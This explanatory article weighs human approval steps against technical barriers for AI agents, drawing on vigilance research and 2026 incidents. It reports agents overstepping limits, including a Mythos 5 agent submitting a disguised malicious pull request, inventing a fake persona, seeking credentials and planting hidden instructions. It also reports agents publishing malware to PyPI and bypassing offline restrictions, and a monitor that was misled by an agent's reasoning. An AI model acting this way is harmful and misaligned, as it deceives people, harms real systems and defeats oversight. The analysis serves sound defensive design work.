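# Human review of AI agent actions: when an approval step works and when a technical barrier is needed

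## Approval steps, technical barriers and the limits of sustained attention

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. A user can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an agent with a database login can delete the records itself. Companies now let agents write files, send messages, make payments and publish code. As a safeguard, a person usually approves each action, watches the agent as it works, or checks the results afterwards.

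Two common claims about human review of AI agent actions are plausible but have exceptions. One is that a reviewer must be able to stop an action before it takes effect, because otherwise review comes too late. The other is that human vigilance is a weak substitute for a limit in the software itself. Judging these claims requires knowing when the reviewer sees an action, and what psychologists have learned since the 1940s from people who watch for rare events.

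### From command to consequence

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer database by merging duplicate entries and removing customers who have left. The agent first lists the tables, counts the rows and looks at a sample, none of which changes the data. It then writes a command to delete every customer with no order in the past two years. The command is only text until the program that runs the model passes it to the database and the database executes it, deleting 40,000 rows. The consequences appear later, when a customer on a three-year service contract, who had no reason to order anything, phones for help and nobody can find the account.

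A write action is a step by the agent that changes something outside the model, such as a deletion, a payment, a message or a publication. An approval step pauses a write action until a person allows or refuses it. Software projects have long used a version of this step in the pull request, a proposed code change that takes effect only when someone with authority merges it.

Stop authority is the power to prevent or halt an action, and it requires both recognised permission and the technical means. A support manager whose job description lets her halt the agent cannot stop a deletion if she has no access to the machine it runs on. An engineer who could kill the process will also let the deletion go ahead if he believes that only the project owner is allowed to kill it.

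A technical barrier is a limit that software, permissions or hardware enforce whether or not anyone is paying attention. In the example, it could be a database login that lets the agent read and edit rows but not delete them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes barriers nested inside one another: an isolated process, then a restricted part of the file system, then network restrictions, then caps on the rate of requests and on spending. It notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI can offer a fully automatic mode because its isolated environment limits the damage. Barriers also make an agent less capable, since one that cannot delete rows cannot finish tidying the database.

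Most real designs combine approval steps with technical barriers. In the approval gate Huang and Zhou describe, fixed rules block some actions unconditionally, other rules allow low-risk actions, and a person decides on the rest. An automated reviewer, a model that allows each proposed action, blocks it or refers it to a person, can do some of this sorting. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against relying on a language model to rate the risk if that model reads the same untrusted content as the request, because hostile text could manipulate the model into giving a low rating. It recommends that fixed rules make the final decision.

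### Before, during and after

A reviewer who is asked before the deletion runs can refuse it, narrow it to customers without a contract, or insist on a fresh backup. The command in the example looks harmless, and only a count of the active contracts attached to those 40,000 rows would reveal the problem. AWS describes a typical mistake in which reviewers see the proposed action without the agent's reasoning, the data behind it or the likely consequences, and review becomes a formality. The same guidance recommends a time limit on each request, after which the system normally blocks the operation, so a reviewer's absence only causes a delay. If the system approved expired requests instead, operations would run without review whenever she didn't respond in time.

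A reviewer who watches an action as it runs can stop only the part that has not happened yet. If an agent is deleting 40,000 customer records in batches of 1,000 and someone halts it after the third batch, 37,000 records remain. If it deletes them all with one command that finishes in two seconds, the reviewer has no time to stop it. Review during execution therefore requires an action slow enough to interrupt, a working way to interrupt it, and a reviewer who notices the problem.

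After-the-fact review means checking an action once it has taken effect, then correcting or reversing it if necessary. The reviewer can no longer prevent the harm but can shorten it, which is sometimes enough. For example, if an agent deletes database rows, the reviewer can restore them from the previous night's backup, but any changes made since then are lost.

Whether an approval step is enough depends on whether the action can be reversed, which depends less on the type of action than on the arrangements around it. A deletion is reversible if there is a tested backup that the agent can't also delete. It can become irreversible later, once old backups expire or other people have acted on the wrong data. If an agent emailed 40,000 customers to tell them that their accounts were closed, no backup would help, and the company could only apologize and correct the mistake.

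A soft warning is an alert that the person who receives it can dismiss, such as a box announcing that the command will delete 40,000 rows and asking whether to continue. A hard limit is a technical barrier that the person performing the action cannot override, such as a database setting that rejects any deletion above 100 rows and that only someone else can change. Trading firms and hospitals have used both for years. An approval step is a hard limit for the agent, but it works like a soft warning for the employee who set the agent to work. That employee wants the job finished and can approve the action with one keystroke, so the step's effectiveness depends on their attention.

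### The long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British air force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. For two hours, observers watched a line like a clock hand move in regular jumps and had to report the occasional double jump. Detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more gradually after that. Psychologists call this decline, which Mackworth reported in 1948, the vigilance decrement.

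The remedies tested for this decline in vigilance are at least as relevant to reviewers as the decline itself. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or even removed it, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of some 75 years of this research. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

The decline is well established, but its nature is still disputed. An observer might report fewer signals because he has become worse at telling them from non-signals, or because he now demands more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who reports 80% of the signals and raises a false alarm on 5% of the non-signals has a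 d′ of about 2.5. If he keeps that sensitivity but demands more evidence, he might report 60% of the signals and raise false alarms on 1.3% of the non-signals.

In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory blamed the decline on this growing reluctance, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor blamed it on lost sensitivity. A pooled analysis of 42 studies by See and colleagues in 1995 found sensitivity losses in most conditions. Thomson and colleagues later objected that observers in modern tasks make almost no false alarms to begin with. That rate has no room to fall, so growing reluctance is measured as lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this artefact is real and that people stop responding for periods, but they think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss entirely. The cause matters to anyone who manages reviewers, because a reviewer who has stopped looking presumably needs a break, while one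 who has grown reluctant to refuse might need a rule that makes refusal easy.

Does any of this apply to a person in front of an approval prompt? Only partly, I think the literature forces one to say.

Mackworth's clock test describes a reviewer who watches a scrolling log of the agent's actions much better than one who answers approval requests. The double jumps in the test were over in an instant, whereas an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch period when the signals stay in view. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* cautions that many laboratory vigilance tasks are dull and involve little work, so it is unclear how far their results apply in an office.

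### When the target is rare

Reviewing an approval prompt is more like visual search than like a vigilance task. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts the fleeting signals of vigilance experiments with screening work, where an expert examines a complex image that remains until she moves on. In such work, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers search cluttered displays, somewhat like those at an airport baggage scanner, and varied how often a target was present. Observers missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The proposed explanation was that people who keep finding nothing learn to give up sooner.

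The best-known challenge came two years later, in Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Participants without the key missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. For those with the key, misses rose from 4% to 10%, a difference too small to count as an effect of rarity. Many observers had seen the tool but answered too fast. If approval prompts produce the same kind of slip, a short delay between approval and execution would let the reviewer cancel a hasty approval before, for example, a deletion runs.

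In three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect of rarity persisted even when participants had the correction key. Fleck and Mitroff had also doubted that haste could explain errors in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They cited a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of rarity on image readers. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found one among expert mammographers. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of their study, the experts missed 30% of the cancers in the clinical setting and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancer was common.

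Reviewers may miss more problems than the overall problem rate suggests, because each kind of problem is rarer still. A reviewer of database commands, for example, may see a bad deletion every month but one that orphans service contracts only once in a career. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening phone game found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

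Attempts to stop people missing rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including adding a second searcher and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers the newest explanation. It analysed 60 people who searched online for a letter T among Ls, with targets in either 10% or 50% of the displays, and who were regularly asked whether their thoughts had been on the task. People again missed more targets when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. The study relies on self-reports of mind wandering, and 10% is not very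 rare, so it does not rule out the older explanations. But mind wandering would help explain why telling searchers to slow down does so little.

### Trust in the machine, and warnings that repeat

Unlike a baggage scanner, an agent usually explains why its command is a good idea, and an automated reviewer may already have marked the command as low-risk. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that people both follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the machine failed to flag. In the database example, the reviewer might approve the deletion because the agent describes the customers as inactive, although the contract count is on the same screen. Alternatively, she might never look at the count because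 no alert appeared.

Parasuraman and Manzey report the bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and conclude that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also describe complacency, a related failure to monitor the machine, which occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Employees who hand work to an agent so they can do something else are normally in this position. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of aviation systems that fail once in ten million hours come to underestimate the chance of failure. Today's agents, which Parasuraman and Manzey's review predates, fail far more often. Their frequent visible errors might keep reviewers more sceptical, but that protection would shrink as agents improve.

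Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. Habituation to warnings is usually called alert fatigue, or approval fatigue when the warnings are requests for permission. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes security analysts sifting large numbers of alerts, most of them false positives. Jane Mackworth proposed habituation as a cause of the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate reproduce data in which both detection and the brain's electrical responses vary with the interval between stimuli, but the two sets of data come from separate experiments and the link between them is loose.

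AWS warns, as do Huang and Zhou, that too many approval requests lead people to approve by reflex. Neither source measures how often this happens, but an experiment on 1,053 people reports rates for agent prompts. Reviewers can get fewer requests by approving a pattern of action once, so that later matches proceed automatically. AWS accepts this for routine operations if each grant covers a specific command or resource and someone can revoke it. A blanket grant for all deletions would remove human review from the case that worried the company.

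### A thousand actions

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer refuses. A false block is the refusal of a legitimate action. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 write actions, of which 10 are harmful. The attentive reviewer in the table misses 30% of the harmful actions and wrongly refuses about 2% of the rest. The 30% figure is borrowed from the search experiments for illustration.

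| Reviewer | Harmful actions refused (of 10) | False blocks (of 990) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 990 (99.0%) | 0% |
| Attentive | 7 | 20 | 977 (97.7%) | 70% |
| Refuses everything | 10 | 990 | 10 (1.0%) | 100% |

If 10 of 1,000 agent actions are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time but stops none of the harmful ones. An attentive reviewer who blocks seven of the harmful actions and 20 of the 990 harmless ones makes fewer correct decisions overall. To overtake him, she would need to block fewer than seven harmless actions. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, blanket approval is right 99.9% of the time. Everyday experience also encourages reviewers to approve everything. Each of the attentive reviewer's 20 mistaken refusals would probably bring a complaint from a colleague whose work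 had stalled, while the three harmful actions she let through may not come to light for months.

Accuracy is the wrong measure because it weights both errors equally. If H is the harm done by a harmful action that goes through and B is the harm done by a false block, the attentive reviewer prevents 7H and causes 20B compared with blanket approval. If we ignore the time she spends reviewing, she is worth having when H is more than about three times B. A mistaken email to 40,000 customers almost certainly does that much harm, but a bad deletion that a tested backup can undo in ten minutes may not.

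## A malicious code change refused before it was merged

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into myNetwork, an open-source program that scans computer networks, but the maintainer refused to merge it. The agent was taking part in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that measures what advanced AI models can do. AISI had not told the agent to attack the project and did not know about the attempt until an alert on 28 July.

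### A hacking exercise with an open door

AISI tests AI agents' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. An agent receives a task, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation of seven models on two ranges, with 122 runs in all. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task, by AISI's count. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The Hacker News, a security news site, warns against ranking the models on these numbers, because AISI has not shown that the models worked under matching conditions. Most of the actions also came from one Mythos 5 agent pursuing one plan, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

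AISI gave the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. Both conditions were standard in its cyber testing at the time, but they differ from the conditions under which the public uses these models. No agent broke out of its isolated environment. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes another factor from AISI's technical report, which is that AISI never explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that agents on the harder range mistakenly received the prompt for the easier one, which could make the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI doubts that this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even with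 the instructions they needed.

AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident because it saw only a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. It also cannot say when the agent understood that its targets were real. The Hacker News reports that the agent's reasoning gave mixed evidence on this, and that AISI had only summaries of that reasoning, which may not be faithful. According to Digi24's *Cum a prins un student un agent AI*, a Romanian version of the Reuters story, Anthropic referred Reuters to a statement that the test conditions did not represent its production models.

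These caveats limit what we can learn from the incident about how often agents attack. They matter less for learning about review, because the people who dealt with the malicious code were not part of the test and didn't know about the test.

### The student and the maintainer

The agent targeted myNetwork because it wrongly concluded that the program's developer was connected to the exercise and that compromising the program would give it control of a machine on the range. It then opened a pull request that it presented as a bug fix. According to The Hacker News, if the maintainer had merged the change, the malicious code would have compromised people working on the program and, later, people who downloaded its installers.

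Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed that the pull request contained hidden malware and posted a warning on the project's page. He had no authority over myNetwork. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that he was looking for open-source projects to help with to improve his CV after more than 20 failed internship applications.

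The agent denied it and invented a second person, who claimed to have found the code clean and urged the maintainer to accept it. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help evaluate the code and, SC Media reports, ran the code in his own isolated environment. Both checks supported his suspicion, and he stood by the warning. The maintainer agreed and closed the pull request "for security reasons".

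In its public summary, AISI credits a human maintainer with both catching and refusing the code. According to later reporting, however, Demir caught it and the maintainer refused it. The difference matters when designing a review process because Demir could not have blocked the merge himself and could only persuade the maintainer to refuse it. It is unknown whether the maintainer would have spotted the malware unaided, and Reuters could not reach them.

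The agent tried to undermine the trust between the two people. Its invented supporter could not merge anything, so the endorsement could work only by making Demir's warning less credible. Demir was one stranger making an accusation, and two users with detailed explanations said he was wrong. Automation bias does not explain why he wavered, since he thought he was arguing with humans. He settled the matter by running the code, because its behavior was evidence that did not depend on who was speaking.

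A project could narrow the gap by letting any credible objection suspend a merge for a day or two. This would give the person who notices a problem limited stop authority, enough to delay the merge but not to decide the outcome. But anyone with fake accounts could use the same rule to delay legitimate security fixes. The idea seems safer inside a company, where each account belongs to a known employee, than on a public site where an agent can pose as several people.

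### What the software enforced

GitHub, the site that hosts myNetwork, lets only authorised accounts merge a pull request. That made the merge a good point at which to give someone the power to stop a change. If the maintainer had been on holiday or had ignored the request, the malicious code would have stayed unmerged and done no harm. The agent needed someone to approve the merge, which helps explain why it spent so much of its effort on people. According to The Hacker News, the whole attempt lasted 34 hours.

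According to SC Media, the agent also tried to obtain credentials that would have let it merge the change itself. GitHub can check that an authorised account is performing a merge, but an agent with stolen credentials could have used such an account to merge the change despite the maintainer's refusal. An organisation that relies on a reviewer to approve merges therefore also has to keep merge credentials away from the agent.

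GitHub also held back the project's automated checks because the pull request came from a first-time contributor. Such checks often build and run the proposed code, so holding them keeps a stranger's code off the project's build machines until a maintainer allows it. This hold is a small approval step with refusal as the default. It probably did not decide the outcome, since the main danger was that the code would be merged and included in later releases.

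Demir's container, an isolated environment for running software, mattered more than his alertness. When he tested suspicious code from the agent, the agent briefly gained access to the container and looked for credentials there, but got nothing useful. If he had run the same code directly on his own computer, he might have become a victim himself while trying to protect the project. Even careful reviewers need a safe place to test suspicious code.

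Isolation also worked in a separate run where nobody was on alert. A Mythos 5 agent published malicious code that later executed in at least 53 containers that GitHub uses for automated maintenance. The Hacker News reports that AISI found no evidence of an escape from any of them. GitHub expects outside code to run in those containers, so the protection did not depend on anyone recognising this code as hostile.

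Much of what the agent did in those days required no approval. It sent emails and files under false identities, and it left hidden instructions where other people's coding agents might read and follow them. The merge approval step could not stop these messages, and recipients could protect themselves only by ignoring them. It also could not stop another Mythos 5 agent, in a test run by a different organisation, from directly publishing a malicious package that reached real systems.

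### The power to stop, without the means to notice

AISI could halt its agents at any time, but it did not notice the unsanctioned activity that began on 25 July until 28 July. Demir had already noticed the attack but could not stop it. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had terminated every run and isolated the machines.

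The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic, which was not designed to follow the evaluation. The route the data took triggered the alert, not the agent's deception of a stranger. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, the monitoring might have revealed its actions later or not at all.

One of the two controls AISI lacked was a limit on where the agents could go online. The Hacker News reports that work on a list of permitted destinations had been in AISI's backlog since April, behind building harder cyber ranges. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open access in cyber tests with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the lack of network restrictions the most surprising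 part of the report, but did not find the attacks surprising given open access and disabled filters.

A list of permitted destinations would have needed some care, because AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, and a good deal of security software is on GitHub. A rule that allowed the whole site would still have let the agent open its pull request. The useful rule would have allowed reading but not writing, so that an agent could download a tool but could not create an account, post a comment or propose a change. AISI would also not have had to predict which project an agent might pick.

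The other missing control was monitoring that could block an action as it happened. AISI planned to have a second model review each proposed action and stop it if necessary before the system carried it out. According to The Hacker News, AISI concedes that this is difficult in a cyber evaluation, because permitted and forbidden actions both look like hacking. An agent that invents a colleague to vouch for its work would stand out in an office, but deceiving a simulated employee might be a legitimate move in a hacking exercise, where only the identity of the target would make it wrong. A fixed rule can check whether an address belongs to the simulated network more reliably than a model can infer it from the agent's account of what it is doing.

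There is now some evidence that the agent's account would mislead a reviewer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's attempt to reproduce the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and they suggest that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A human or automated reviewer who reads that the target is fictional has a reason to approve the action.

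Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. So a company can't assume that an agent will hold back an action, or refer it to a person, just because it can recognise the harm. The result does suggest a check worth trying, in which a system asks the model before each risky action whether it would harm real people, and blocks the action if the answer is yes. It's unclear whether the model would still answer honestly once its actions depended on the answers.

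Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports from this analysis that when Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The attack was therefore likely from that point on, but the 83% does not apply to fresh runs. Only nine of the original 43 Mythos 5 runs involved unsanctioned actions of any kind.

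AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and that most evaluation work could resume. Three weeks later, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Real-time monitoring is progress, but the share of harmful actions it catches also matters, and measuring that share would require a set of actions already known to be harmful.

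In August AISI also said it intended to work with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of the incident. METR does not appear to have published one by late October. AISI has seen similar behaviour from a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges Into Supply* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the model tried to plant malicious code in simulated open-source projects, so no real maintainer had to catch it.

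### Vigilance or a barrier?

AISI concluded that some of the attempts came close to succeeding, and that their failure depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that could hold against a stronger agent. There are good reasons to agree. No one had assigned Demir to review the pull request. He was a student who was there because he needed something for his CV, and he nearly talked himself out of a correct warning. A project cannot count on someone like him being there each time. A better agent might also write malicious code that survives a test in a container, or argue more convincingly when someone objects.

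AISI's contrast understates the role of the merge gate, which was itself a technical barrier. The gate kept the code out of the project unless someone approved it, however inattentive people were. AISI acknowledges elsewhere in the report that human review and good security practice limited the damage. The agent could get past the gate only with stolen access, but the maintainer could have merged the malware at any time, so people still had to work out what was wrong with the code.

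The gate also gave Demir time to look at the pull request, doubt himself, run a test and ask for another opinion. Without it, his warning would have come after the merge, and some users might already have downloaded the code. This is good evidence that a reviewer needs the power to stop an action before it takes effect. It is weaker evidence for the claim about vigilance, because vigilance did work here, with the help of a barrier that gave Demir time.

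A stricter barrier would have made sense at AISI, which had no need to let its agents write to strangers' projects. The maintainer of myNetwork could have stopped the agent's pull request by refusing all contributions from unknown people, but that would also have blocked any useful change from someone like Demir, who had come to the site hoping to contribute to projects where nobody knew him. An open-source project that shuts out newcomers makes false blocks like these, and may lose the people who would have noticed the next problem.

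This case doesn't show how often human review catches malicious code, because the known record is only one malicious pull request and one refusal. A reviewer who caught half of such requests would produce that record half the time, and one who caught 5% would produce it one time in 20. The agent replaced its malicious code with new versions, three in all, as people objected. Counting those as three successes would be wrong, because everyone involved was already suspicious after the first warning, so the rarity that makes reviewers miss malicious code no longer applied.

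Cases that come to light through an alert bystander are also a biased sample, since a malicious change that everyone overlooks goes unreported. AISI partly avoided this bias by searching the transcripts of all 122 runs, which gave it a good chance of finding a successful merge as well as a failed one. It is now auditing older evaluations for comparable behaviour. Estimating a usable catch rate would still require many maintainers, each reviewing known malicious changes mixed with ordinary ones, and a count of how many ordinary changes they rejected.

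## A malicious package published without review

On 18 July 2026, a week before the attempt on myNetwork began, another Mythos 5 agent published a working malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which people install most Python software. Unlike the agent in the myNetwork attempt, it didn't need a maintainer's agreement. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI withdrew it. The agent used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's live database.

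### Eighteen minutes and nine days

The first account of the case is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Anthropic began its review a week earlier, after OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic checked 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. All three happened in hacking exercises run with the company Irregular. According to the prompts, the agents had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

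Accounts differ on how long the package was public. Anthropic said "roughly one hour" in July. Its longer assessment in September first gave about 90 minutes and then, after a correction, less than an hour. The journalist Hakan (2026) checked PyPI's public log for *Edition 14* of the newsletter readwrite and found that PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes. The log is the best evidence because PyPI's systems recorded it at the time. It also fits the package's entry in OSV, a public vulnerability database, which has a publication time about 16 minutes after the upload (*MAL-2026-10779*, 2026).

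Anthropic credits PyPI's own security systems with noticing the malicious package and says they removed it automatically. Hakan's story for the newspaper Der Standard credits a man from Vienna. Both could be right. PyPI's report on the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks (2026), in which attackers put malware into two established packages, describes an automatic quarantine that reports from trusted outsiders can trigger. If that happened here, the man spotted the malware and software acted on his report without waiting for PyPI's staff.

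Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed on the day. Anthropic found the incident on 24 July and sent notices to the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the end of the month had not detected anything themselves. The package was gone in 18 minutes, but the break-in that followed may have stayed hidden for nine days. Withdrawing the package did not retrieve the credentials or undo the agent's access to the database, so the security company could only replace the credentials and work out what the agent had seen.

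### No reviewer before publication

PyPI makes uploads public immediately. Its staff and outsiders who scan new packages can get a package removed, but only after it is public. PyPI's registration checks did delay this agent. It settled on its plan before its 70th action and published at around the 1,400th, after spending most of the time in between trying to open an account. But those checks concerned who could register, and no one had to review what the package did before it was published.

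Anthropic could have ended the run at any point during those roughly 1,300 actions. But it had no approval step for the upload, and nobody was following the log closely enough to anticipate the upload. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner.

It is less clear that an approval step would have stopped the upload. If the system had asked a staff member whether the agent could publish a package to PyPI, she would have believed, as both companies did, that the exercise had no internet connection. Publishing to a simulated registry may even have been the intended solution, though Anthropic is unsure. She could have approved the request in good faith. The agent's long search for an account would have given her more reason for suspicion than the request itself.

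A working network barrier would have stopped the upload whatever a reviewer believed, and Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The case is stronger evidence for technical barriers than for giving reviewers the authority to stop an action, because a reviewer with full power to refuse can still approve a harmful action if she is wrong about what it will affect.

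PyPI supports an approval step that lets maintainers require a person's review before a new version of their project is published. This helps when an attacker has gained access to an established project's release process. It doesn't stop a stranger from registering a new project name and uploading malware under it, because the stranger would be the one giving the approval.

### Exposure as rate multiplied by time

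When nobody can refuse a publication in advance, the number of systems it reaches depends on how fast people use it and how long it stays up:

exposure = rate of use × (time to detection + time from detection to removal)

Anthropic's July figures give a rate of about 15 systems an hour. Hakan's figure of 18 minutes for the same 15 systems would make the rate 50 an hour. The last column of the table uses LiteLLM, one of the two infected packages in PyPI's report. People downloaded its malicious versions more than 119,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes, or about 47,000 times an hour.

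| Time from upload to removal | At 15 systems an hour | At 50 systems an hour | At LiteLLM's rate (downloads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.5 | 8 | 7,800 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 50 | 47,000 |
| 1 day | 360 | 1,200 | 1.1 million |

These figures all assume a constant rate, which is probably wrong for the agent's package. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, whose scanners deliberately install new packages to look for malware. Such scanners tend to install a package soon after it is uploaded and then move on. Removing the package after ten minutes might therefore have spared far fewer than five sixths of the systems, and leaving it up for a full day might have added only a few more. Alternatively, ordinary users might have started to find the package, which imitated a popular tool called MLflow. Hakan notes that the real MLflow was downloaded about 778,000 times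 that day. If 1% of those downloads had gone to the imitation, it would have been downloaded nearly 7,800 times.

The calculation also counts every exposed system equally. Most of the 15 scanners ran the package without any reported loss, but one leaked the keys to a company's database. Removing the package sooner reduces the number of systems that run it, but even removal after two minutes could have been too late if that scanner had been the first to run it.

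Malware in popular software can do a lot of damage before anyone detects it. The first report about LiteLLM reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and quarantine took another 1 hour and 12 minutes. Assuming a constant download rate, people had downloaded the malware about 62,000 times before the first report. The other package, Telnyx, was up for 3 hours and 42 minutes even though the automatic system quarantined it.

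Users can reduce the rate themselves. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any package published in the last few days, for example three. A company with that setting installs a package only after the registry has had time to check it. Given the timing in PyPI's log, the agent's package would never have reached such a company's machines. The cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a way to let those through. Somebody still has to open new packages during the waiting period, as the scanners did on 18 July, when one of them became the victim.

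### Publications that others had already read

Even a harmless publication can be hard to take back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that was trying to improve on a public benchmark. The benchmark is a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the contest's instructions called for a pull request on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to keep it offline and then opened one.

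OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already read it and used the method. Six successive record submissions cite it. One came from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, which found the idea on GitHub while a different company was testing the model on the same contest.

With myNetwork, the harm would have come from merging the pull request, so the maintainer's refusal prevented it. Here, any harm came from opening the pull request, because anyone can read a public pull request whether or not the project accepts it. A maintainer who refused it within a minute would have protected the project's code, but OpenAI's secret would already have been public.

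The third case began in February 2026, when an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because, PC Gamer reports, the project had reserved that task for human contributors. According to Willison, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The AI Incident Database lists *Report 6871* (2026) under an incident whose title describes the agent as having "allegedly" published the post. That caution is reasonable because outsiders cannot easily tell how much a person behind the account directed.

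Shambaugh had the authority to block the agent's change to matplotlib's code. When he did, the agent attacked him on its blog, which he had no authority to stop. He expected that people who found the post might be confused but could ask him about it or look up the original exchange. He was less sure how another agent would interpret it.

Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute and quoted him saying things he had never said. He suspected that its writers had asked a chatbot for quotes and that the chatbot, unable to open his blog, had made them up. Ars Technica later admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. Shambaugh now had two sets of false statements to answer, and he had to rely on each publisher to correct them or on readers to look further.

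### When checking afterwards is enough

Reviewing packages after publication still has a major advantage at PyPI's scale because it doesn't delay releases. People create 700 to 800 new projects there every day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 750 projects before publication would take about 23 people working eight hours a day, including weekends, and that doesn't count new versions of existing projects. Nearly all the projects would be harmless, and people are most likely to miss what they're looking for when it is rare. Honest programmers would have to wait for a check that might not catch much.

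A reviewer can also judge what an action did if the review happens afterwards. Before the action, the reviewer often has little more than the agent's description of what it will do. When the scanners installed the package on 18 July, analysts could see what information it collected and where it sent that information, without relying on the agent's account.

That advantage disappears if the later reviewer also relies on the agent's account. Anthropic replayed the case to a monitoring model it uses to check transcripts after a run. When the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, in which the agent kept calling the environment a simulation, it flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

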